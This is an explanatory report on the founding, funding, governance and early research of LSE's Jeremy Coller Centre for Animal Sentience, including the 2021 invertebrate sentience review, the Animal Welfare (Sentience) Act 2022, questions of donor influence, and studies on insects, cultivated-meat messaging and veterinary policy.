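# The Jeremy Coller Centre for Animal Sentience at LSE: founding, funding and structure

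## How the centre was founded

The Jeremy Coller Centre for Animal Sentience is a research unit at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). Its researchers study what non-human animals feel and how laws, policies and everyday habits should change in response. The centre is part of LSE's Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method and is directed by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of biology. The Jeremy Coller Foundation, a UK charity, has committed £4 million to it. LSE announced the centre in March 2025 and opened it that September, after Birch had spent five years studying animal sentience on a European research grant.

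### What sentience is

Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain, pleasure, hunger or comfort. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021; "the 2021 review"), a report for the UK government, used this definition. A sentient animal need not reflect on its feelings or understand that others have them too. But sentience is more than nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli by a nervous system. A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away by reflex and feels the pain afterwards, so an animal that recoils from heat may or may not be feeling anything, and it cannot tell us which.

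Whether an animal is sentient matters in ethics because, as Birch and colleagues write, a sentient being has interests, and it is wrong to act without adequately considering them. It also matters in law because some statutes depend on it. The UK's Animal Welfare Act 2006 covers only vertebrates, but ministers can extend it to an invertebrate if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animal can experience pain or suffering.

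### ASENT and the 2021 review

Birch's first book, *The Philosophy of Social Evolution* (2017), was about the theory of social behaviour. His shift to sentience grew into a full research programme in 2019, when the European Research Council gave Birch, then an associate professor, a Starting Grant for early-career researchers. The grant funded the Foundations of Animal Sentience project, or ASENT. The EU's research database lists the grant as €1,469,188 (CORDIS, *Foundations of Animal Sentience*), which LSE (2019) rounded to €1.5 million. Royal Holloway, a partner university, dates the project from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2024 (*Foundations of Animal Sentience*), though LSE at one point expected it to end in 2025.

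ASENT's two main questions were how to study sentience scientifically and how that science could help people design better policies, laws and ways of caring for animals. According to the CORDIS project description, Birch's team would identify the capacities that justify treating an animal as possibly sentient, map how sentience varies between species, devise experimental tests using bees, and work out which aspects of sentience matter most to welfare and ethical status. The bee experiments, run with Queen Mary University of London, produced evidence that bees weigh a harmful stimulus against a reward. "Obviously this is not proof of pain," Birch said in CORDIS's *A framework for animal sentience*, but he argued that it should still affect how people treat insects.

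The project had its largest practical effect through a separate commission in 2020, when the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) hired LSE's consulting arm to review the evidence of sentience in two groups of invertebrates: cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimps). Birch led a team of five, who drew on more than 300 studies. They adapted a 1991 checklist written with vertebrates in mind. The original counted responses that could be mere reflexes as evidence and put too much weight on opioids.

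The new list has eight criteria. For each one, the team rated its confidence that a group of animals meets it, considering both the amount and the quality of the research. A "low" rating means that the evidence is thin, not that the animals probably fail the criterion. Only criteria rated "high" or "very high" count towards the total. A total of seven or eight is "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six is "strong", three or four is "substantial", and two is "some". With fewer than two, sentience is "unknown or unlikely".

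| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Penaeid shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptors for harmful stimuli | Very high | High | High |
| Brain regions that integrate the senses | Very high | Very high | Low |
| Pathways linking those receptors to those regions | High | Low | Low |
| Painkillers or similar compounds change the response to harm | High | Very high | Medium |
| Trade-offs between threat and reward | Medium | Low | Low |
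| Flexible protection of an injured spot | Very high | Very high | Low |
| Learning to associate or avoid harm | Very high | High | Low |
| Seeking out painkillers when injured | High | Very low | Very low |
| **Criteria counted** | **7** | **5** | **1** |

True crabs are an example of how the grading worked. Nobody had recorded from a crab's pain receptors, so the rating for those receptors was based on genes that crabs share with other animals and on receptors found in insects. The evidence of self-protection is that, after researchers injected an irritant into one claw, crabs rubbed it with the other claw and, while walking, put the uninjured claw to the ground about four times as often. The evidence of learning is that crabs shocked in a lit chamber were slower to enter it a day later than crabs that had received the same shocks in the dark.

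Other results were contrary or inconclusive. Morphine reduced one species' defensive reaction to shocks, but it left another species limp, so the drug may have dulled movement rather than pain. The criterion, however, requires only an effect consistent with pain relief. In a harder learning test, 36 of 66 crabs chose a shelter where they had been safe and 30 chose one where they had been shocked, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody had tested whether an injured crab will seek out a painkiller. Crabs met five criteria, the minimum for a "strong" rating.

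"Strong" means less here than it sounds, according to Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (2025). They point out that no defender of the framework has claimed that meeting five criteria guarantees sentience, or even raises its probability above a set figure such as one half. Unconscious humans meet several of the criteria, and rats without a functioning higher brain still protect an injury flexibly. The threshold marks the point at which the law should take precautions, and Fischer and colleagues defend it by precedent. When the United States extended its animal welfare law to birds in 1970, the published evidence on birds would have met only three of the eight criteria. This is a decent argument for the threshold as a rule for lawmakers, but it does little to show that crabs feel pain. The paper is also not fully independent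 of the framework, since Alexandra Schnell co-wrote both it and Birch et al. (2021).

Birch's team recommended that the law treat all cephalopods and all decapods as sentient, including commercially farmed penaeid shrimps, which met only one of its criteria. The team reasoned that lawmakers already protect every vertebrate on evidence from a few laboratory species, such as rats, and that grading some 15,000 decapod species one by one would leave most of them unprotected because nobody had studied them. This is a reasonable approach to law-making, but the public statements went further than the team's grades. LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) announced "strong scientific evidence" for all three groups, although the team had rated the evidence for lobsters only "substantial". The animal welfare minister, Lord Goldsmith, said it was clear that "crustaceans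 and molluscs can feel pain".

### What the 2022 Act changed

The government had introduced its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill in May 2021. It covered only vertebrates but allowed ministers to add invertebrates later. Birch's team wanted broader coverage, and so did McCulloch, who urged Parliament in *Written evidence submitted by Dr Steven McCulloch (AWB0041)* to include cephalopods and decapods from the outset. The review appeared on 19 November 2021, and the government agreed the same day to extend the bill. The House of Lords took up the amendment at Report stage on 6 December, and the Act received Royal Assent on 28 April 2022. Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) give the review as the background to the amendment, so Birch's claim to have influenced the law is well supported.

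The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* requires the Secretary of State to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee. The committee may report on whether the government has paid "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings. A minister must then respond in Parliament within three months, but does not have to accept the committee's advice. Defra states that welfare need not take precedence over other considerations. The Act applies only to the policies of UK ministers, not to those of the devolved governments, and places no duty on cooks, fishing crews or farmers.

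In LSE's *Seeing animals differently* (2025), Birch complains that Parliament left the rules on slaughter unchanged, and says guidance should now rule out boiling lobsters alive. The same article calls the Act the first protection for decapods in UK animal welfare law. This is not quite right, because the 2021 review lists a 2006 transport order that already covered invertebrates. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'* (2026) points out that the Animal Welfare Act 2006 still omits decapods and cephalopods, and that scientists can experiment on decapods without the licences they need for octopuses.

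### The precautionary approach

The review left open what a society should do when it cannot be sure that an animal feels anything. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes asking whether an animal is a "sentience candidate" rather than whether it is sentient. An animal qualifies if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and if scientists know enough about it to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Ignoring those risks is negligent, but no particular precaution follows automatically. Precautions should be proportionate, and Birch proposes that citizens' panels judge this by debating whether each one is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with how society handles other risks. Birch leans towards caution because decision-makers have repeatedly been too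 confident that sentience was absent, a reason given briefly in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025).

Under this scheme, Birch counts adult insects as candidates but lists the suborder that contains the penaeid shrimps only as a priority for investigation. This is more cautious than the 2021 recommendation to treat those animals as sentient in law. The scheme also relies on experts to assess the evidence and the public to decide on the response. *Sentience and society*, a peer-reviewed commentary, objects that this takes too little account of the values already present in the science. The 2021 grades illustrate the problem, because calling five criteria "strong" and four "substantial" is partly a judgement about which mistakes are worse.

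### The announcement and the opening

By 2025 Birch was a full professor who had completed a European project, helped change the law, published a book on sentience and policy, and served on a working group on AI sentience in 2022–23. Jeremy Coller, the private equity investor behind the Foundation, sought someone with this kind of background. At the opening, Coller said that accepting that animals are sentient "is what led me to the door of Professor Birch".

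LSE announced the centre on 25 March 2025, with Birch as its first director. Its stated purpose was to develop new ways of studying animals' feelings and to use the science to design "better policies, laws and ways of caring ...". The second aim repeats the second of ASENT's two questions almost word for word. LSE (2025) added an emphasis on outcomes: guidance for policymakers on shifting public attitudes, research to help animal advocacy groups design more successful campaigns, and a code of practice for the AI industry.

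Birch published a founding statement the same day. Britain, it runs, once led the world on animal welfare and has since lost its ambition. The remedy is a set of "ethical moonshots", meaning "ambitious, long-term impact targets", and LSE (2025) lists three initial priorities under that banner:

- AI that benefits animals and does not make cruelty easier, in settings such as driverless cars, chatbots and automated farms.
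- Respect for "even the smallest" sentient beings, above all the crustaceans and insects that people farm in huge numbers.
- Help for people to act on the concern for animals they already profess, starting with psychology experiments on what changes their choices.

The centre's programme is openly partisan. The centre set out to improve the lives of animals as well as to study them. Birch wrote of keeping up "the pressure on the industry" over insect welfare and of building an evidence base for "effective animal advocacy". These aims are relevant to weighing the centre's results, but they do not make its research unsound.

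The centre opened on 30 September 2025 with a public event and a panel on how AI helps and harms animals. Its three principals had somewhat different ideas of what it was for. Larry Kramer, LSE's president, described it in March as work on "important subjects that don't always get the attention they deserve", and at the opening as an area where universities' intellectual capacities could make a difference. Coller, who told the audience about becoming an animal rights activist, hoped that AI would do for animals' experience what the Rosetta Stone did for hieroglyphics. Birch had the broadest aim, which was "to remodel the way people see, think about, and relate to other species" (LSE, *Animal Sentience*).

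### Whether it is the first of its kind

Birch called the centre "the first of its kind in the world" in March, and LSE repeated the claim at the opening. Neither compared it with other centres, although there are obvious comparisons. The Royal Veterinary College in London already had a Centre for Animal Welfare when the 2021 review came out, and its deputy group head, Charlotte Burn, was one of the review's five authors (Royal Veterinary College, *Lobsters, octopuses and crabs recognised as sentient beings in UK Law*). In Vienna, the Messerli Research Institute has combined animal cognition, ethics and welfare since the early 2010s. Lewis & Clark Law School in Oregon has had a Center for Animal Law Studies since 2008.

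So universities had centres on animal minds, ethics, welfare and law well before LSE did, and at least one was just as interdisciplinary. The claim is plausible in a narrower sense, because LSE's may well be the first permanent university centre to make sentience itself its main subject and to connect the science of it directly to policy. Even then, much of what is new is that the centre is permanent, since Birch's team had been doing that kind of research at LSE since 2020.

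## Who pays for the centre and how it is run within LSE

How long the centre lasts depends largely on one gift. The Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) lists £4,000,000 due to LSE "through to and including 2036". This gives the centre a main funder for about eleven years, more than twice as long as the European grant that funded ASENT. Neither LSE nor the Foundation has announced funding beyond 2036.

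### The £4 million commitment

The £4 million is a grant commitment, which the Foundation has promised but not yet recorded as spending. Its policy is to record a grant as spending in the year it makes the offer, unless the offer is conditional. It records a conditional grant only once the recipient has met the conditions, and until then it discloses the sum in a note to the accounts. The LSE money appears in that note, so LSE probably has to meet conditions before the Foundation pays. The conditions are not public and may be no more than a yearly progress report.

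The Foundation's commitments to Tel Aviv University, its largest grant recipient, all depend on the university "fulfilling all agreed requirements, at the donor's sole discretion". The LSE entry has no such clause, which suggests that LSE has better terms, but the entry is only one line long and the agreement behind it may well contain further conditions.

The Foundation also granted LSE £189,138 that year, but does not state whether this was an early part of the £4 million. The full £4 million is still listed as due at the end of the year, which suggests that the grant was extra, perhaps to help set up the centre. But the entry lists the sum as due "in total", which could refer to the original pledge. The Foundation's giving to LSE therefore comes to either £4 million or about £4.19 million.

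The £4 million averages about £333,000 a year over the twelve calendar years from 2025 to 2036, though neither side has published the yearly instalments. This average is about a third more than ASENT's grant, which was roughly £250,000 a year.

LSE's pay scales give a rough idea of how many posts the gift could fund. LSE's *Research Officer in Animal Sentience (Animals and AI)*, a 2025 job advert, offered £42,679 to £51,000, and LSE (2026) lists the same range as £43,277 to £51,714 from August 2026. The midpoint of the newer range is about £47,500, so an average year's funding would cover seven such salaries. National insurance and pension contributions typically add a quarter to a third to the cost of each salary, which reduces that to between five and six posts. The real number is probably lower, because the centre also has to pay for events, travel and experiments. LSE has not said whether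 the gift covers Birch's salary, but if it does, the number would be lower still. One step on the professorial scale in LSE (2025) is £109,499 before employer costs, about a third of an average year's funding.

If salaries grow by 2% a year, a fixed £333,000 will also fund about a fifth fewer posts in 2036 than in 2025.

The Foundation's next accounts, for the year to March 2026, should show what LSE received in the centre's first months. They are due by 31 December 2026, according to Endole's company-data page *Jeremy Coller Foundation*.

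### Coller and the Foundation

The money comes ultimately from Jeremy Coller, who founded Coller Capital, a firm that buys investors' existing stakes in private equity funds. The Swedish investment group EQT completed its purchase of the firm on 31 August 2026, for a base price of $3.2 billion paid almost entirely in EQT shares. Coller still runs the business as a division of EQT, according to EQT (2026). The sale came well after the pledge to LSE, so the original pledge was not made from its proceeds.

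Coller also chairs the Foundation's five trustees and provides most of its income. In the year to March 2025 he gave it shares worth £21.7 million, about three-quarters of its income. The Foundation spent £13.0 million and ended the year with reserves of £175.6 million, including £49.7 million in funds that Coller Capital managed. The LSE commitment is about 2% of those reserves, which the Foundation can easily afford, so the main financial risk to the centre is a dispute over the conditions.

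The Foundation's legal purpose is general, and it also supports business education and pensions research. Its main cause, though, is factory farming. The trustees aim to limit, and "ultimately seek to end", the cruelty of intensive livestock production, along with its harm to the climate and human health. Two of its projects matter most for understanding the centre's place in its work:

- FAIRR (Farm Animal Investment Risk & Return) informs investors about the financial risks of intensive animal farming and helps them press food companies to change. It cost the Foundation £7.9 million in the year to March 2025, or about 60% of its spending. Its members manage more than $90 trillion, but FAIRR does not control that money.
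- The Coller Animal Law Forum promotes changes to law and policy on intensive farming around the world.

An average year of the LSE gift would cost the Foundation about 4% of what it spent on FAIRR in 2024–25.

### The Coller Dolittle Prize

The Jeremy Coller Foundation and Tel Aviv University announced the Coller Dolittle Challenge in May 2024 to reward research on two-way communication between humans and other species. According to the Foundation's *Creating a better future through strategic Collaborations*, the challenge pays $100,000 a year until a team solves the problem. That team receives a grand prize of a $10 million equity investment or $500,000 in cash. A team qualifies only if the animal communicates independently, without recognising that it is communicating with humans.

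The correct figure for the prize is $10 million, as given in LSE's *The Jeremy Coller Foundation*. LSE's account of the centre's opening mistakenly gives it as $10 billion. The $10 million is an equity investment, which buys a stake in a business. A team that wanted only prize money would get $500,000 instead.

Birch served as a scientific judge for the prize in 2026, according to LSE's *Events*. In October the centre hosted a public lecture by that year's winner, Julie Elie of the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how zebra finches communicate. Coller presented the award at the same event.

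### Other funders and the staff

Some of the centre's work has other funders. LSE's *Veterinary Policy* credits Open Philanthropy and LSE's Global School of Sustainability with supporting the research of Steven McCulloch, who had urged Parliament to include cephalopods and decapods in the 2022 Act. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the centre's second large outside funder. It has funded campaigns for farmed animals for years, so it is not noticeably more neutral than Coller.

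The Global School of Sustainability also pays for a two-year research assistant on a project about attitudes to cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells). LSE advertised that post, *Research Assistant ("Pre-Doc")*, at a salary of £36,513 to £41,565. A joint LSE and New York University seed fund supports a project with two more research assistants. LSE has not published the size of any of these grants.

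Birch is both director and principal investigator, so he sets the strategy and answers for the research. The centre manager, Jackie McAndrew, handles impact and administration. LSE's *Centre Manager (Impact and Administration)* (2025) describes a job that includes managing staff and budgets and working with the director on strategy. Most of the researchers belong to one of the four priority areas. The table combines the names in LSE's *People* with McCulloch's post.

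| Priority area | Researchers | Funding named besides the Coller gift |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes and behaviours | Feiyang Wang, research officer; Frédéric Basso, associate professor of economic psychology; Kristina Kiminiūtė, research assistant | Global School of Sustainability, for cultivated meat |
| Invertebrates | Eva Read, PhD student | None; the PhD is part of ASENT |
| Animals and AI | Kristina Kiminiūtė; Olivia Railton, fellow | Future Impact Group, through an outside fellowship |
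| Veterinary policy | Steven McCulloch, research fellow | Global School of Sustainability; Open Philanthropy |

This is a small team for four research themes, and several of its members are students, assistants or fellows on outside schemes. LSE does not state which posts the Coller gift pays for. It advertised the manager's job as permanent, but the research post on Animals and AI was "open-ended subject to funding", so that post can end if the funding runs out.

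### Its place in LSE and its advisory board

The centre does not seem to be one of LSE's formal Research Centres, despite its name. LSE's *Can we talk to the animals?* (2026) calls it "a research unit within LSE Philosophy", and LSE treats departmental research units as a separate category. LSE's Research Committee supervises the formal centres and regularly reviews them with outside assessors (LSE, *Research Centres*). For departmental units, the committee relies on reports from the department's own research committee, normally every three years (LSE, 2024). If the centre is a departmental unit in this sense, its main academic overseers are Birch's colleagues in philosophy, and their first report would be due in about 2028.

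The centre also has an advisory board. LSE describes its members as "leading experts across related disciplines and institutions" but does not name them on the staff page, so readers cannot tell from it how independent the board is or whether anyone from the Foundation sits on it.

Under LSE's general rules, *School Advisory Boards* (2017), such a board advises on strategy, helps with fundraising and acts as a "critical friend", but it must not try to direct academic matters. Its members may sit on a selection committee as advisers but cannot take part in the decision to appoint. A funder may have up to two representatives on the board, and LSE can waive the usual time limits on membership to keep a major donor represented. The unit's head must send the School Secretary, LSE's senior governance official, a list of members and a short report each year, so LSE should already have the names.

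### Whether the donor can influence the research

There are good reasons to ask. Coller, after whom the centre is named, is a self-described animal rights activist who has called humans "a speciesist species", meaning that they discount the interests of other animals because they are not human. The Foundation's trustees expect the centre to do research that helps "the emerging animal advocacy sector". Birch has judged the Foundation's prize, and in 2026 he spoke at its Animal Law Forum about influencing UK animal welfare policy. LSE also has an interest in keeping donors happy. At the centre's opening, LSE's president, Larry Kramer, spoke about the financial difficulties of British universities and presented Coller with a plaque.

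The Foundation also has a financial interest. It has set aside £36.7 million to invest in sustainable farming and alternatives to animal protein, and by March 2025 it held £4.1 million in such investments. They are meant partly to further its charitable aims and partly to earn a return. Research that makes people more willing to eat alternative proteins could, in principle, raise the value of these investments. The centre's work on cultivated meat is close to that kind of research, although LSE's Global School of Sustainability pays for the research assistant on it. The sums are small for a foundation of this size, and any return goes to the charity. Still, the centre should mention the connection when it publishes on alternative proteins.

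Before accepting a large gift, LSE investigates the donor. LSE's *External Funding Ethical Review Board (EFERB)* lists checks on the source of the donor's wealth, close business associates, sanctions and bad press. Under LSE's *Ethical Acceptance of External Funding Procedures*, two members of that board decide on gifts between £1 million and £4,999,999, and the full board decides on larger gifts and on smaller ones that raise concerns. Two members would therefore normally decide on a £4 million gift. But LSE changed its thresholds in September 2025, six months after announcing the gift to the centre, so a different procedure may have applied.

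The board's job is to approve the source of the income, but a donor with a spotless record can still want a particular answer. LSE's protections against this are its ethics code, which commits the School to independence from outside parties and to "the freedom to research and convey findings", and its ban on advisory boards directing academic work. Where a gift creates an advisory board, though, LSE guarantees its freedom to use the money only "within the terms of the agreement", and those terms can specify much of what the gift is for.

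Nothing public suggests that Coller or the Foundation has interfered with the centre's research. Birch's main positions also predate the gift. The 2021 review had already recommended protecting crabs and shrimps, and *The Edge of Sentience* had argued for taking insects seriously before LSE announced the gift. It seems much more likely that Coller chose an academic whose conclusions he already liked than that the gift shaped those conclusions.

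That kind of selection can still shape a body of research, and it continues in the centre's hiring. LSE listed "strong dedication to the mission" of the centre among the essential criteria for both the research officer and the research assistant. This is a reasonable requirement for a campaigning organisation, but in a research unit it may discourage applicants who doubt that insects feel anything, or who think that welfare labels do little good, and the centre would benefit from having such people. The most likely bias is therefore in which questions the centre asks and which findings it promotes. Peer review can catch errors in the centre's published studies, but it does little to make up for studies that its staff didn't want to run.

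The public terms of the gift are its total, its final year, its broad purpose and the centre's name. The instalments, the conditions, any reporting duties, any right to a seat on the advisory board and what would happen if Birch left are not public. LSE has been reluctant to discuss donors before. In 2021 it refused to disclose recent gifts from fossil fuel companies, saying this would make it harder to raise private money, according to the student newspaper article *LSE and BP locked into permanent relationship*.

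## Research on invertebrates, public attitudes and the veterinary profession

By December 2026, fourteen months after it opened, the centre had published little research outside its AI programme, mainly a philosophy article on insects, a conference poster on promoting cultivated meat, and two opinion pieces in a veterinary journal. Its planned book on invertebrates and its report on insect sentience, which policymakers would probably find more useful, had not appeared.

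### Invertebrates

Animal welfare research has mostly concerned vertebrates, although people kill far more invertebrates. Insect farms alone kill over a trillion animals a year, according to an estimate cited in Birch's *Ethics for a large sentient world* (2026). So far, the centre is responding mainly by bringing existing knowledge together. LSE's *Invertebrate Sentience* describes a "policy-relevant report on insect sentience" and an academic book with contributions from scientists, philosophers, policymakers and industry, but gives no publication date for either.

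Matilda Gibbons, one of the programme's researchers, worked on some of the key experiments on pain in bees. In one, bees selectively groomed an antenna that had touched a hot probe. In another, they avoided standing on a hot pad to feed unless it was the only way to reach a high-quality reward. Birch also cites a 2023 study in which researchers edited fruit flies' genes so that their mouths could detect capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot. After sipping it, the flies ran about and pulled at their mouthparts, and flies reared on food containing it starved to death. All of this work came out before the centre opened.

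The evidence is weaker for some of the insects that people farm. Researchers applied the eight criteria of the 2021 review to insects and found that flies and cockroaches met six, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence*. Bees, wasps and ants met four, crickets and grasshoppers three, and beetles two, partly because few people have studied pain in beetles. Mealworms, a common farmed insect, are beetle larvae. Birch's 2024 book counts adult insects as sentience candidates, but farms kill black soldier flies mostly as larvae, so the "strong" grade for flies is only limited evidence that the farmed larvae feel pain.

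Birch argues for welfare codes because farmers can take sensible precautions before scientists settle the question of sentience. In an interview with Falling Walls, a science foundation, he proposed working with industry on codes of best practice for shrimp and insect farms, along with rules on humane slaughter, transport and handling. In *Insect welfare matters and the UK can lead the world*, Birch (2024) made the case for insect standards to food manufacturers. The timing is good because a young industry can change its methods more cheaply than an established one. But a code needs details, such as how densely to stock larvae and how to kill them quickly. Both proposals predate the centre, which has not yet published a code.

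The UK government has no set procedure for acting on such evidence either. On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals asked ministers to create a process for deciding when new evidence should trigger a review of an animal's legal status. *Open Letter to the UK Govenment* (Veit, 2026) reproduces their letter, which they did not present as the centre's work. Without such a process, ministers could ignore the centre's insect report.

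### Birch on insects and ahimsa

Birch's article asks what people would owe insects if insects can suffer. Many defenders of animal rights, including Birch, think sentience brings at least a right not to be harmed without good reason. Yet people kill insects on a vast scale to prevent malaria, rid pets of fleas and grow crops. Birch calls this conflict the insect challenge and considers four ways out:

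- Only animals with complex minds have strong rights. The philosopher Tom Regan held a view of this type, which required a sense of one's own future, among other things. Birch objects that chickens, cows and pigs might fail the test too.
- Only animals in a certain relationship with people have strong rights, which would leave out most insects. Birch finds no good account of why the duty not to harm should depend on a relationship.
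- All sentient animals have rights, but human interests easily override them. By that logic a farmer could shoot a whole herd of elephants for trampling a field, which hardly counts as respecting animal rights.
- All sentient animals have strong rights. People would then have to give up insecticide-treated malaria nets, and more children would die.

Birch looks for a better answer in ahimsa, the principle of non-harm in Hinduism, Buddhism and Jainism. Its ancient form is tied to escape from the cycle of rebirth, an idea Birch does not think secular ethics should accept. But in 1926, Mahatma Gandhi worked out a more practical version during a public argument about killing stray dogs. Gandhi held that a duty to care for someone can override the duty not to harm, but only if the carer remains committed to nonviolence and uses violence only when it is unavoidable. This could justify hanging an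 insecticide-treated net over a child's bed without justifying every commercial use of pesticides.

Three commentaries appeared with the article. Pepper (2026), in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures*, defends the fourth option, arguing that strong rights can conflict, so a serious human interest may sometimes take priority. Birch (2026), in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, replies that a single insect almost never threatens anyone's health or food supply; only the whole population does. Killing individuals for what their species does collectively, Birch argues, does not treat them as holders of rights. This reply seems right, but Gandhi's alternative also has problems.

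In *Ethics for a tragic world*, O'Brien (2026) argues that Gandhi's view is unsuited to the problem of animal suffering. One objection is that duties of care do not extend much beyond people one knows personally or professionally, and Birch concedes that this is "pretty much right". This limits Gandhi's principle, which covers a parent with a malaria net but much less clearly covers a health ministry buying nets for millions of strangers. Birch does not fully endorse the framework, and accepts that it condemns much of modern industrial life.

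Hurn and Badman-King would rather look for ways to live with insects than for ways to justify harming them. Birch answers that nobody can avoid having to justify some harm. Even Skanda Vale, the Welsh religious community they hold up as an example, gives its animals deworming drugs that are toxic to dung beetles. The article is a serious contribution to animal ethics, but it contains no new evidence about insects and gives lawmakers little to use directly. Birch acknowledges the Foundation's funding in the reply.

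### Attitudes and the cultivated meat study

Many people say they care about animals but still buy meat from intensive farms. LSE's *Human Behaviour and Attitudes* describes a programme that uses psychology and behavioural science to understand why. The programme's first results concern cultivated meat, which the UK approved for pet food in July 2024.

For *Animal-sentience messages outperform health-safety messages in promoting cultivated meat*, Wang, Kiminiūtė and colleagues (2026) first conducted 33 interviews across 12 countries with cultivated meat companies, investors, regulators, conventional meat organisations and others around the industry. Most interviewees talked about economic viability, and many thought animal welfare was a divisive and commercially risky selling point. They preferred to promote health, safety, taste and price.

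The team then tested that assumption in two online experiments, each with four groups. Participants saw a message about either animal sentience or health and safety, and the meat was for either people or pets.

| Sample | Effect tested | F statistic | P value | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 870 UK dog and cat owners | Message, meat for people | F(1, 866) = 9.54 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 870 UK dog and cat owners | Message, meat for pets | F(1, 866) = 15.18 | < 0.001 | 0.017 |
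| 1,227 people, representative of the UK | Message, meat for people | F(1, 1223) = 6.64 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 1,227 people, representative of the UK | Whether the message effect differs between pet owners and others | F(1, 1219) = 9.29 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The sentience message did better in all three direct comparisons. In the representative sample, where 46% of participants owned pets, it did better than the health message among pet owners but made no significant difference among those without pets. The researchers suggest that pet owners may feel more conflicted about meat because they love animals and feed their pets other animals.

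These effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. The message explains roughly 0.5% to 1.7% of the variation in people's answers, as measured by partial η². The largest effect was on pet food. If one owner were picked at random from each message group, the one who had seen the sentience message would be more accepting about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages worked equally well.

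The experiments also had no group that saw a neutral message, so they cannot show whether messages about sentience attracted people or messages about safety put them off. The second explanation is plausible because the UK's Food Standards Agency reports that 85% of people have concerns about cultivated meat, particularly its safety, and a message about safety may remind them of those concerns. However, *Investigating the market for cultivated meat as pet food*, an earlier survey, found that owners worried about whether the product was healthy for pets, and suggested that messages about safety and nutrition could bring easy gains. The LSE result is better evidence on which message works, because the LSE team compared actual messages while the survey asked about people's worries.

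The bigger weakness is that the team measured acceptance, not purchases. One of its interviewees said, "People say they want sustainability, but they don't pay more for it." Asking people what they would accept cannot show how to close the gap between what they say and what they buy. LSE's *Animal sentience messaging outperforms health and safety in promoting cultivated meat* (2026) rightly calls these "early findings". The poster gives no result for pet food in the second experiment, and its text does not mention the Foundation's investments in alternative proteins.

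### Vets and meat reduction

The centre's veterinary policy programme, which was not among the three priorities LSE announced in March 2025, examines the positions that veterinary associations take on farmed animals, with pigs as its case study. Its researcher, Steven McCulloch, a vet and political scientist, made similar arguments before the centre existed, for example in *The vet profession has failed to protect pig welfare* (2024).

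In *Vets must support meat reduction for the benefit of people*, a one-page article in the journal *Vet Record*, McCulloch (2026) argues that national veterinary associations should campaign for a 50% cut in meat consumption by 2050. McCulloch reasons that vets have duties to public health, animal welfare and the environment, and that intensive livestock farming damages all three. No national association has adopted such a target.

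McCulloch (2026) offers an explanation in *A call for scrutiny of the veterinary profession*. Livestock vets, whose clients are farmers, tend to lead their associations' farming policy, and the more numerous pet vets defer to them. Journalists, charities and politicians in turn defer to vets. McCulloch's best example is tail docking. UK law bans routine docking of pigs' tails and requires a vet to certify exceptions, yet about 80% of pigs still have their tails docked. Vets are directly responsible for those certificates, so it is fair to ask them to account for the figure.

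The case for the meat target is weaker. McCulloch cites the EAT-Lancet Commission, an international group of scientists, but its 50% figure applies to red and processed meat. The UK's Climate Change Committee recommends a 35% cut in all meat. The difference between cutting red meat and cutting all meat matters for welfare because replacing beef with chicken means farming more animals, often in worse conditions.

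Farm vets have objected that livestock systems differ too much for a single target. They point out that much British pasture cannot grow crops, and that replacing British meat with imports could move the environmental damage abroad. They also credit cooperation between vets and farmers with a large fall in antibiotic use. The British Veterinary Association (BVA) already promotes "Less and Better", under which some people eat fewer animal products and spend the savings on higher-welfare ones. The BVA therefore accepts some reduction, and disagrees with McCulloch mainly about whether to set a numerical target.

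### The dispute over Proposition 12

California's Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept without enough room to stand up, lie down, turn around and stretch their limbs. The ban applies wherever the farm is, and it rules out pork from systems that keep pregnant sows in gestation crates, metal cages too narrow to turn around in. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023, and the pork industry has since asked Congress to override it.

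The American Veterinary Medical Association supports the industry's proposal. In a letter to Congress, the AVMA (2026) argued that no single way of keeping animals suits every circumstance, and that vets need the freedom to recommend what is best for each herd. It wrote that Proposition 12's requirements "are not scientifically based" and have not reliably improved welfare. It also warned that separate state rules would be costly, could affect disease control and would let one state dictate to the others. The American Association of Swine Veterinarians also supported the proposal, according to Feed Strategy's *Veterinary groups urge Congress to support farm bill provision on Prop 12*.

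McCulloch replied in *Vet Record* in August 2026 that this position is incompatible with vets' responsibilities and that the AVMA must withdraw it, according to LSE's *The AVMA must withdraw support for overturning Proposition 12* (2026). More than 720 veterinary professionals also signed a letter against the proposal, which a division of the campaign group Humane World for Animals (2026) organised. They listed sores, infections, prolapse and muscle weakness among the harms of crates, according to The New Lede's *Veterinarians press Congress to preserve state animal welfare laws* (2026). At the AVMA's convention, the delegate Martha Smith-Blackmore asked why the AVMA's letter contradicted the sow housing policy that delegates had approved a year earlier, as Vet Candy's *AVMA Under Fire* recounts.

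McCulloch's argument on welfare is stronger than the AVMA's. The AVMA is right that more space does not guarantee good care, but in its letter it cites no studies and does not explain how a sow benefits from spending months unable to turn around. Its points about trade between states are reasonable political arguments, but vets have no special expertise in them. As of July 2026, the House draft of the farm bill included the proposal and the Senate draft did not, according to Sentient Media.

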